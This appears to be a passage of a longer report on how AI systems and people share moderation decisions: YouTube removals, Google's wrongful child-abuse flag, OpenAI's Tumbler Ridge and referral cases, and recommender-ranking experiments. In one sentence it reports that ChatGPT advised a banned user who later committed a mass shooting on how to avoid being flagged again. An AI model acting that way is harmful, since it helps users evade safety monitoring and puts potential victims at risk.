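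Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the removed videos, up from over 87% a year earlier. The large change in 2020 was in who decided what to do with a video once it was found. These figures measure only detection, so the change looks small.

Nobody knows how many of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. If every wrong removal was successfully appealed, there were 161,000. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 5.7 million. Appeals also can't show how many harmful videos stayed up, and YouTube said it made its choice to reduce that number.

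### Three judges of the same ten comments

If a reviewer and a model made exactly the same mistakes, neither could correct the other. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system, professional moderators and 863 users judged ten real comments from the news site AOL. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or doxxing (revealing someone's private details). The AI system either published a comment and sent it for checking or held it for approval, and a professional moderator then made the final decision. In a later survey, users said whether they would leave each comment up.

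The AI system published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals allowed five. They agreed on only six. The four disagreements were over both hate speech comments, one case of doxxing and one of sexual content. Chance alone would have produced about five agreements, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.2. With so few comments, though, one different verdict would change the agreement rate by ten percentage points.

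Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%. This doesn't make the AI system more accurate. Users wanted to keep the two doxxing comments 91% and 78% of the time, and a person whose address is online might reasonably not want them to decide. People can also recognise the same harm and still disagree about what a platform should do. In more than a third of the votes to keep a comment, users gave the reason that it was toxic, but not enough to remove.

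The comparison shows that the three parties judge differently, but not who was mistaken, because it has no independent right answers and Barnoy rejects the idea that professionals are a neutral standard. Users saw only the comment's text, without the article or the rest of the conversation. OpenWeb, the company that moderates the comments, ran the survey and paid some of the research expenses. The AI system's choice to publish was also provisional, since a person was going to check the comment anyway.

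The study does show that professional review changed outcomes. The professionals blocked three comments that the AI system had already published and allowed one that it had held, so they were evidently not just approving its decisions.

### When sharing the decision helps

Different mistakes are necessary for synergy, but the person also has to know whom to believe. Suppose that AI is right with probability a, that a person is right with probability h, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them is right in a share d of cases:

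d = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)

If the person settles on the right answer in a share q of those cases, and keeps the right answer whenever both have it, their joint accuracy is

ah + qd

The results on hotel reviews and birds give rough values for q. They are only illustrations, because the mistakes were probably not unrelated.

| Task | Joint accuracy | Estimated q | q needed to beat the better of the two |
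|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Birds | 90% | 86% | 61% |

With the hotel reviews, when only the person or only the AI was right, people chose the correct answer more than half the time. But the AI was right in 69% of those cases, so overall accuracy was lower than if people had followed the AI every time.

This problem grows as models improve. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and a model 95%, she needs a q of 68% to improve on the model. If the model is right 99% of the time, she needs a q of 92%.

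A reviewer working with a model can do better if she can reliably tell which of them is right. Their confidence is sometimes a guide. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people gained most from AI help when they were unsure and the model was confident. Confidence doesn't help when both are confident and wrong. For example, a reviewer and a model would probably both be confident that "Love the new curtains" was harmless if neither had seen the threat that came before it.

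An AI system's track record could also help people judge when to trust it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people worked in teams with AI systems to answer questions. Alone, people got slightly more than a third right. Choosing the best of a team's AI systems for each question would have got about three quarters right, but the teams got 81.7%. They gained mostly by replacing a wrong answer with a correct AI suggestion, though they sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper recommends showing people, as they work, where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject. A platform could similarly tell a reviewer, for example, that its model has misjudged a third of recent posts containing a certain reclaimed slur.

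These teams achieved synergy even though people alone were much weaker than the AI, contrary to the usual pattern in the 2024 analysis. This may be because people often recognise a correct answer they couldn't have produced themselves. For example, someone who has forgotten the name of a river may remember it as soon as the AI suggests it. When software suggests that a comment is a compliment, a moderator can't recognise the answer as correct in the same way, so she needs evidence from outside the comment.

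Finding that evidence takes time. Suppose a reviewer with 30 seconds per case reaches a q of 60%, while one with ten minutes and both account histories reaches 90%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the first reviewer lowers its accuracy and the second raises it. Reviewers will have ten minutes per case only if the platform sends them few cases.

But the comment is either visible or hidden while a reviewer takes her time. In the AOL study, the AI system published one comment containing someone's private details, and a professional later blocked it. A platform could hide such a comment before reviewing it, since a few hours' delay usually does its writer little harm, while a stranger can copy an address in seconds.

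## Who decides on threats, self-harm and child abuse?

A wrong decision about calling the police may be harder to reverse than hiding a comment for a few hours. Google once reported an innocent father to the police, while OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people. Software flagged both cases and employees then looked at the evidence, so requiring a person to approve every serious decision would have prevented neither mistake.

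### The father's photographs

One night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a New York Times report that calls him only Mark, describes how Google came to treat him as a suspect.

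Google looks for child abuse images by matching uploads to known ones and by using AI. Mark's photos were new and could not match known images, so the AI presumably flagged them. Google's moderators then agreed that the photos broke the rules, according to a later Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. Google disabled his account that month and reported him. Slashdot's *Dad Photographs Son for Doctor. Google Flags Him as Criminal, Notifies Police*, which also draws on the Times, adds that Google refused his appeal within days. Mark learned of the police inquiry only in December. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reported that the inquiry had lasted nearly ten months and concluded that "no crime occurred".

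The police saw far more of Mark's data than a moderator normally would. Newser's *Google Deletes Dad's Account Over Medical Photos of Son* lists his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. A close-up of a child's genitals doesn't show that a nurse asked for it. The family's messages might, but most people wouldn't want a Google employee to read those. Google could have asked Mark for a letter from the doctor, which would have revealed much less about him.

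Google defended its actions in a statement that 9to5Google reprinted, saying that its child safety experts review flagged content and consult paediatricians. Google got the case wrong even though it had human review and specialist advice, at least in general.

It then refused to restore the account even when Mark had the police report clearing him. He lost his email, his phone number and more than a decade of contacts. A father in Texas had a similar experience. Kashmir Hill, who reported both cases for the Times, later said that neither man recovered his account. Even if the police sometimes clear guilty people, Google could have returned Mark's contacts and family records without giving him a working account. Some of this harm was permanent only because Google didn't return them.

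It is unclear how often such mistakes happen. Tsai (2023), in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, cites the Times' figure that Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over such material in 2021. If one in a thousand of those decisions was wrong, Google wrongly disabled more than 270 accounts that year. One mother lost her account because her nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked, and waited four months to get it back. Google now tells users, in *Your account is disabled*, that they can sign in to read an explanation and start an appeal. An appeal helps someone like Mark only if the person reviewing it considers more than the picture.

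### The account flagged before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother, her half-brother, five pupils and an educational assistant in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

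CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which the account did not appear to meet. The company also said it avoids reporting too readily because of privacy and because an unannounced police visit can distress people.

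O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that people had reviewed the account before the ban. She also disclosed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

Banning someone makes more sense on a social network, where it protects the audience, than in these conversations, which nobody else was reading. The ban blocked one account but left the user free to open another. According to a Mother Jones report cited in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, ChatGPT advised her on the new account about how to avoid another flag.

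Who made the decision is in dispute. Michigan Public (2026) reported that lawsuits filed in April allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes later complaints, which allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. No court has established these claims. If they are true, the reviewers did their job but lacked the authority to act on their conclusion, a problem that more training for reviewers would not fix.

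More evidence may emerge from the lawsuits, which OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December the judge ordered the chat logs unsealed on 8 December, with limited redactions. The logs can show what reviewers could see in June 2025, but not what they told their managers. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

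A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations but probably didn't know about the guns. The best argument for a report is that the police, who knew about the guns, would also have learned about the conversations.

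### What referrals have led to since

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, DW reported. O'Leary had already written that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company published this total without an earlier figure for comparison or the number of referrals that led to arrests or charges.

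The number of referrals alone can't show whether the new approach works. Real attackers are so rare that most referrals could be mistakes, since wrongly referring just 1% of 20,000 harmless flagged accounts would produce 200 referrals. Counting attacks isn't enough either, because when the police prevent one, the case can look like a false alarm.

A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil spent almost two months sending ChatGPT messages about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June 2026, three days after receiving the information and one day before the date by which they feared he would act, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report.

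A police official said that officers had confirmed everything the platform reported. In the man's house they found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, which the police thought might point to suicide. His lawyer says the man was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that he spent 54 days in custody and left without charges, though the investigation continues and he is barred from contacting his son. The evidence so far is consistent both with OpenAI having saved the boy's life and with a man having lost 54 days of freedom over fantasies.

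OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If he wrote about a contract killer after ChatGPT had asked him to continue a story, the message means something different from what it appears to mean alone. Withholding the replies does little to protect his privacy, since his own words are the private part, and it removes context that could help either side.

A referral in Florida had a clearer result. A man had described to ChatGPT how he would abduct and kill his former girlfriend. Software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them and OpenAI told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her. This account is second-hand, from bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild. It describes the kind of danger that the woman with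 the screenshot faces.

### When the writer is the one in danger

A police visit meant to protect a suicidal person might also harm them. The Brazilian farmer had written about provoking officers into killing him, and sending armed police to someone in that state could lead to their death.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Software can do this immediately, without human review, because giving the number to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm.

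The argument for this policy is that people who expect a police visit may stop confiding in anyone, including a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. But a hotline number does little for someone who has already decided not to call it. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. ChatGPT may suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. This matters because people in deep distress may be among those who talk longest.

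Telling a relative is a less drastic step than calling the police. If reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent without revealing the conversation. In April 2026 it also announced that adults would be able to choose a trusted contact in advance. Notifying that contact respects privacy better than a police report, because the user has agreed to it and picked the person, but it doesn't help people who have nobody to name. Notifying a parent has a different problem, since the parent may be the reason for the teenager's distress.

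All of this depends on recognising the danger. On a social network, a friend might notice the teenager's post about his guitar and ring him, but no friend would see it in a private chat.

### What the companies' policies say

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the fullest procedure. Software flags an account, then trained reviewers look at the conversation and any pattern over time. They ban the user, dismiss the flag or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Reviewers' access to user data is limited.

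| Danger | Who looks at it | Who may hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence against others (OpenAI) | Software, trained reviewers, then investigators | Police, if the risk is imminent and credible |
| Self-harm by an adult (OpenAI, 2025) | Software | No police referral; ChatGPT suggests crisis lines |
| Acute distress in a teenager with a linked account (OpenAI) | Software and trained reviewers | Parents |
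| Child abuse images (OpenAI) | OpenAI, then the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | Police, through NCMEC |
| Child abuse images (Google, 2022 statement) | Software, then child safety experts who consult paediatricians | Police, as in Mark's case |

Meta promises that people will have a key role in reports to the police but doesn't say what that role is. None of these descriptions gives a deadline for a review, although whether it is better to act before or after a review depends heavily on time.

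### Acting first and reviewing later

People who favour automatic action can point out that some harms happen before a human can review the content, such as an attack planned for eight when the reviewer starts work at nine.

Suppose that p is the probability that a threat is real, F is the harm of a wrongful report and A is the harm of an attack. If the company reports at once, its expected loss from wrongful reports is (1 − p)F. If it waits for a review, it risks an attack during the wait, which has probability q when the threat is real, so the expected loss is pqA. Assume that the review is always right and that a report always prevents the attack. Reporting first is then better only if

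q > (1 − p)F / (pA)

With p = 0.1, F = 100 and A = 10,000, the limit is 90/1,000, or 9%. The company should take an hour to review the case unless the chance of an attack within that hour is above 9%. Reports don't always prevent attacks, so the real limit is higher.

If the platform is only hiding a post, F might be 1, and the limit falls to 0.09%. That supports hiding an exposed address before anyone reviews the post. It also supports freezing an account, provided the company keeps the contents and actually reviews the case. Google disabled Mark's account quickly, but its later review left him no better off.

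Speed mattered less at Tumbler Ridge, where more than seven months passed between the flag and the shooting. That was enough time to investigate thoroughly and revise the decision several times. In Brazil, if the plan was real, a further two-day delay anywhere between OpenAI and the state police might have made the response too late. A deadline should therefore depend on when the harm might happen, and someone still needs to review a case again if it has no date.

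### Requiring a person's approval

Having a person approve each report before it is sent would catch many simple mistakes, such as treating the woman with the screenshot as the author of the threat. Reviewers can also recognise song lyrics and the plots of novels.

The usual objection to having people decide is the cost of staff, but the published figures make it look weak for threats of violence. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter come to about two a day, so investigators could spend a full working day on each. There are far more child abuse reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, though some concern the same user or image. At ten minutes each, 15 people could approve them. But if only one alarm in 20 deserved a report, checking every alarm would take about 290 people.

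An exception for exact copies of known abuse images would reduce that number. Someone has already established what such an image shows, and a second look would only expose another reviewer to it. A person's approval is worth the time for new images, like Mark's. OpenAI notes in its child safety report for 2025 that NCMEC also reviews reports before sending them to the police, which adds a check by people outside the company.

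But approval did not help Mark, because Google's moderators judged the same photographs as the software. Giving them Mark's messages might have cleared him sooner, but such access would also let employees read the private messages of everyone the software wrongly suspects. Asking the user for context is often better, except when the question could alert an abuser, who might destroy evidence, or a violent man, who might act sooner.

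### Clinicians and investigators

A paediatrician is more likely than a general moderator to recognise an infection, and someone trained in threat assessment should be better at telling a violent fantasy from a plan. With two referrals a day, OpenAI can afford to employ such specialists, and it says that they already help.

But a psychiatrist who reads a chat log has not met the patient and can't ask questions, whereas the police in Tumbler Ridge had been inside the house. Specialists may also disagree, and waiting for a panel of them makes little sense when someone says he has a gun and is on his way.

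The larger difficulty is who has authority over the decision. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI had the right specialists and ignored them. A company could require anyone who overrules an investigator's recommendation to have relevant training and record their reasons. It could also exclude staff who manage its reputation from the decision. These steps cost almost nothing, and an outside inquiry could later check whether the company had taken them.

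### Fixed criteria

Written criteria let reviewers on different shifts reach the same decision and let users know what the company will do with private conversations. They also make it harder to drop a case to avoid an embarrassing report.

OpenAI had a written criterion in June 2025, and its reviewers may have applied it correctly, because an attack more than seven months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If so, the fault was in a rule that treated a credible threat without a date only as a reason for a ban.

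OpenAI's revised criteria allow it to refer an account even if the user doesn't discuss a target, means or timing. According to Mother Jones, though, the shooter had discussed attacking a well-known mall, so the lack of a target may not have been why the account wasn't referred. The written policy also still includes the phrase "imminent and credible" risk. O'Leary says that OpenAI would now refer the account, but outsiders can't tell that from the wording. Global News asked when the company had changed its rules and got no answer.

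A better rule might separate credibility from timing. A credible threat with a near date would go to the police at once, while other credible threats would go to an investigator within a day. The investigator could contact a police threat-assessment unit instead of sending officers to the door, and would have to review the case again after a set time. This would produce more reports about people who never meant any harm, but fewer of those cases would begin with an unannounced visit.

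Criteria can also become law. The Next Web (2026) noted in April that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and that OpenAI's changes were voluntary. British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, has since urged the province to keep pressing for changes to the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). A legal duty would also apply to companies that care less about their reputation than OpenAI does. But if the law punished missed threats and not wrongful reports, companies would be tempted to report anything doubtful. The police would then have to find the dangerous cases among many more reports, and officers would read many more people's conversations.

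Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prefers disclosure to wider police reporting. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals. The most useful figure would concern the people it banned for violence but did not report. Having independent investigators reassess a sample of those cases, without knowing what happened later, would show whether Tumbler Ridge was a rare misjudgement or the kind of case that regularly went unreported under the old rule.

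## Who chooses the values a recommender follows?

OpenAI's investigators could spend a day on each police referral, but nobody can examine feeds that closely. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recorded 196 million items that 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. At ten seconds per item, about 270 people would need a full working year to review them. They would still miss much of what a recommender does, because a selection of harmless posts can leave someone angrier or worse informed. People therefore control a recommender mainly by choosing its aims, deciding how to measure them and testing the results.

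### From a concern to a ranking

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found a common pattern in how large companies had changed their recommenders to serve some value. People name an outcome they want more or less of, turn it into something they can measure, and use the measure to change what the system recommends.

Clickbait is an early example. Recommenders that maximised clicks rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Once engineers had named the problem, they tried simple metrics, such as how long readers stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. These worked better, and the companies used them to make clickbait less common.

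In March 2026, YouTube began asking viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video feels like "AI slop", according to The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. The scale measures viewers' impressions rather than how the video was made, so a historian who narrates her own films without showing her face could get a bad score.

Engineers can include such a measure in the model's training objective, or use it to move or drop items just before the user sees them. They can also leave the formula alone and, when choosing between two new versions of the system, launch the one that shows less clickbait. This last method would not appear in a recommender's published code.

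Stray and Vendrov's team criticise this approach as reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and each new measure can take months or years to develop. Companies focus on the problems that designers and their friends notice, and the solutions reflect the designers' moral views.

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) merged four existing lists of values, one of them from a large BBC study of users, and added ideas from sources such as care ethics and African philosophy. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, then rated how much each value mattered for a particular kind of recommender. The final list covers themes such as usefulness, well-being, human rights, public discourse and safety, with possible measures and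 design changes for each value.

The list doesn't settle what to do when values conflict. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and she asks for dieting videos. Hiding them may protect her health, but it overrides her wishes and relies on a guess about an illness she may want to keep private. Several of the people who drew up the list worked for Meta, Google or Spotify, so they knew what a company could build, but most people whose feeds the list might affect had no part in writing it.

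### Adding hostility to the score

The ranking formula from the first section adds up predicted reactions, each multiplied by a weight. A platform can subtract a term for a value it wants to protect:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ − λh

Here h is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how hostile the post is, and λ is the weight on hostility. The platform would instead add a term for something it wants more of, such as useful information.

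Suppose a town is arguing about whether to close its library. One user calls all the closure's supporters vermin, another explains what the library costs, and the insult gets more reactions.

| Post | Sum of predicted reactions | Predicted hostility | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Explanation | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

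The insult ranks first when λ is below about 0.21, and the explanation ranks first when λ is above that. Someone has to choose λ, which means deciding how many reactions are worth giving up to avoid an insult.

A higher λ also makes the model's errors more damaging, so the more a platform wants to reduce hostility, the more accurately it has to measure it. For example, the feed might also include the woman's screenshot of her former partner's threat, with a reaction score of 0.30. If the model fails to account for the caption and gives the post a hostility of 0.9, its score at λ = 0.3 is 0.03, and it falls below both posts about the library. If the model correctly classifies the post as quoting a threat against her and gives it 0.1, the score is 0.27 and it ranks first. At λ = 0, the error would not affect the ranking.

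### When the measure misses the value

The predicted reactions have a similar problem, because people don't always approve of what they click on. YouTube says it learned this in 2011. For example, a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on one video after another and find only fans talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%.

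People sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

YouTube checks the model by holding back some survey answers during training and comparing them with the predictions. This is good practice, but these answers also come from people who fill in surveys. Suppose 2% of viewers answer and 80% of them are satisfied, while only 50% of the others are. The true share of satisfied viewers is 50.6%, but a model that predicts about 80% for everyone would pass the test. YouTube could reduce the problem by trying harder to get answers from a small random group of viewers who usually ignore the survey.

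People's habits can also differ from what they want on reflection. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*, interviewed 15 people about recommendations that made them uncomfortable. One had searched for adult products once, out of curiosity, and kept seeing them. Another watched horror during the day but hated getting it at night. A system that learns only from behaviour would have trouble distinguishing curiosity from lasting interest, or detecting that the same person wants different things at different hours.

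Stray and Vendrov's team suggest showing people a summary of their past month and asking them, after some thought, how well it fits their goals. They expect considered judgements to be better than immediate ones. This seems right for someone who regrets a night of random videos, but reflection can also mislead. A man may tell a survey that he wants documentaries because he would like to be someone who watches them, yet be happy with football clips after work. If his answers and habits keep differing, the platform has a reason to ask him again, but not to assume that the more impressive answer is the true one.

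### Raters who train a model

YouTube also uses a measure that viewers don't control. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that outside evaluators judge videos by public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each video, and that doctors assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. These evaluators are separate from the reviewers who remove videos. A demoted video stays available in search and may still be recommended to the channel's subscribers. Google's help pages still describe this use of human evaluators.

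This spreads human judgement over far more videos than people could ever watch, and it deliberately overrules some viewers. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it doesn't want to recommend the video. The evaluators' influence is limited because they apply the same guidelines that Google uses for search results, and the people who wrote those guidelines decided what the evaluators should look for. The questions about borderline content include whether a video is "insensitive or intolerant", which covers much more than false claims about medicine and could easily apply to a harsh comedian's video.

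YouTube said that by autumn 2019 Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure depends on which videos YouTube counted as borderline. Suppose people had been watching 100 hours of such videos, and YouTube's model had flagged 60 of those hours. If demotion cut the flagged hours to 18 and left the other 40 unchanged, the total would fall by 42%, but YouTube would report 70% if it counted only flagged videos. An outside panel could check the figure by rating a random sample of recommended videos from before and after the change.

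YouTube also says that demoting tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and that it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. Gizmodo noted when covering the 2019 change that borderline material had attracted more engagement on Facebook. Both can be true, because a video that most people avoid may still start long arguments on a platform where replies are easy to write.

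### Editors, users and panels

On a news page, people can still read everything before an algorithm arranges it. *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation* (Atreja, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier audit of Apple News, which had both an algorithmic list of trending stories and a list chosen by editors. The algorithm showed about 50 stories a day, many about celebrities such as Justin Bieber. The editors chose about 20 and were more likely to pick stories about policy issues and international events.

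Editors and an algorithm can also choose stories for the same page. Atreja and colleagues cite a study of a news app in which journalists judged how relevant and newsworthy each story was, and an algorithm used those judgements to make the final choice for each reader. The editors' rating would be another term in the formula, and its weight would determine how far a reader's habits could move an important story down the page. This works because a newsroom produces few enough stories for editors to read them all. A social network would have to predict the editors' ratings, as YouTube does with its evaluators' ratings.

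Users can also state their own wishes. The "Not interested" button is a crude way to do so, and most of the people Liu and colleagues interviewed found its options too vague. Some also feared that content they wanted to avoid for a while would disappear permanently. The researchers built a tool that lets people write rules in ordinary language, such as no horror at night, switch them on and off, and see what it filtered out and why. In a one-week trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, 24 participants found it helpful, though a week is too short to show whether they would keep their rules up to date.

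People often overlook gaps in their own instructions. For example, a parent who asks for no politics may miss the news that the council is closing her child's school. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had software interview people about such cases before it built them a feed on Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred this feed to one built from their own written description. But more detailed control takes more effort, as Feng et al. (2025) point out in *PILOT*. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, which is probably more than most people would adjust.

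*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* warns that people can feel more satisfied with such a control even if it does nothing, and can fail to notice large effects from one that works. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) therefore tested whether X users could tell a feed ranked by their own values from X's usual one, and concluded that the method produces a recognisably different feed. This is a useful first test, but people could recognise the feed and still regret having asked for it.

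Users can't settle questions that concern everyone, such as how far to demote insults about other people, through their individual settings. A public panel could decide these instead. *What are you optimizing for?* describes a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The service then allocated deliveries using a Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each model's ranking. The new system distributed food better, and people saw it as fairer.

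A platform could use the same method to set λ. For example, 100 panel members could rank three settings, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no penalty | mild | strong |
| 35 | strong | mild | no penalty |
| 25 | mild | strong | no penalty |

The mild penalty wins with 125 points, ahead of the strong penalty with 95 and the no-penalty option with 80. If the panel counted only first choices, the no-penalty option would win with 40 votes. Whoever chooses the voting rule can therefore decide the outcome, as can whoever selects the panel.

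The food delivery service was also a small organisation whose members shared a purpose. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes a method closer to what a large platform would need. A representative sample of a country's public would score news stories for their civic value, and recommenders would use the scores. This could give people more than the choice EU law now offers between a personalised feed and an unpersonalised one. It is still a proposal, and scorers would struggle to judge local disputes they know nothing about.

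### Experiments that reordered real feeds

Whoever chooses a value also needs to know whether ranking by it changes anything. Researchers worked with Meta on several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which showed posts in chronological order, reduced reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on political polarisation. None of these changes targeted hostile content directly.

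Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted partisan animosity in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in Science in 2025). In the summer before the 2024 election, 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on X. An LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved polarising posts down for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept their usual order.

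The participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

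Two points is a small change, and the uncertainty range for the warmer group was wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 points. However, the opposite results in the two groups make it more likely that the posts were the cause. The researchers chose people whose feeds contained at least some politics, so the effect on an average user could be smaller. They found no clear change in time spent, likes or reposts, although the study might have missed a small one.

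An earlier survey experiment, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), also reduced hostility between parties by moving such posts down. Putting warnings on the posts instead backfired with conservatives. Demotion may have worked better partly because people didn't feel lectured, but that also gave them less chance to object.

Stray, Baker and colleagues tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned people to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. They measured polarisation by asking how people felt about both parties and whether they would be comfortable with friends from the other side.

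| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Favoured posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also demoted insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which people or groups took views usually associated with the other side | No clear effect |
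| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that an LLM expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No clear effect |
| Add News | Added news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person with the usual one about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Not everyone would consider that an improvement.

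The evidence for even this small effect isn't very strong. The researchers examined ten main outcomes. If none had really changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level. But they chose the outcomes and the averaging in advance, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the result broadly agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues. They found no clear effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side or well-being.

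A ranker can end up serving a different value from the one its designers chose. Researchers designed the Add News ranker to improve people's knowledge of the news. It didn't detectably do so, but it reduced polarisation as much as any other ranker. It also made people's reported experience of social media slightly worse. Whether a company kept Add News would therefore depend on whether it judged rankers by polarisation or by user satisfaction.

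The effects on business were small and mixed. People with changed feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. This is evidence against the idea that any change to a feed must reduce the time people spend on the platform. Six months is too short to rule out users leaving over several years if they enjoy the service less.

### Who can run the tests

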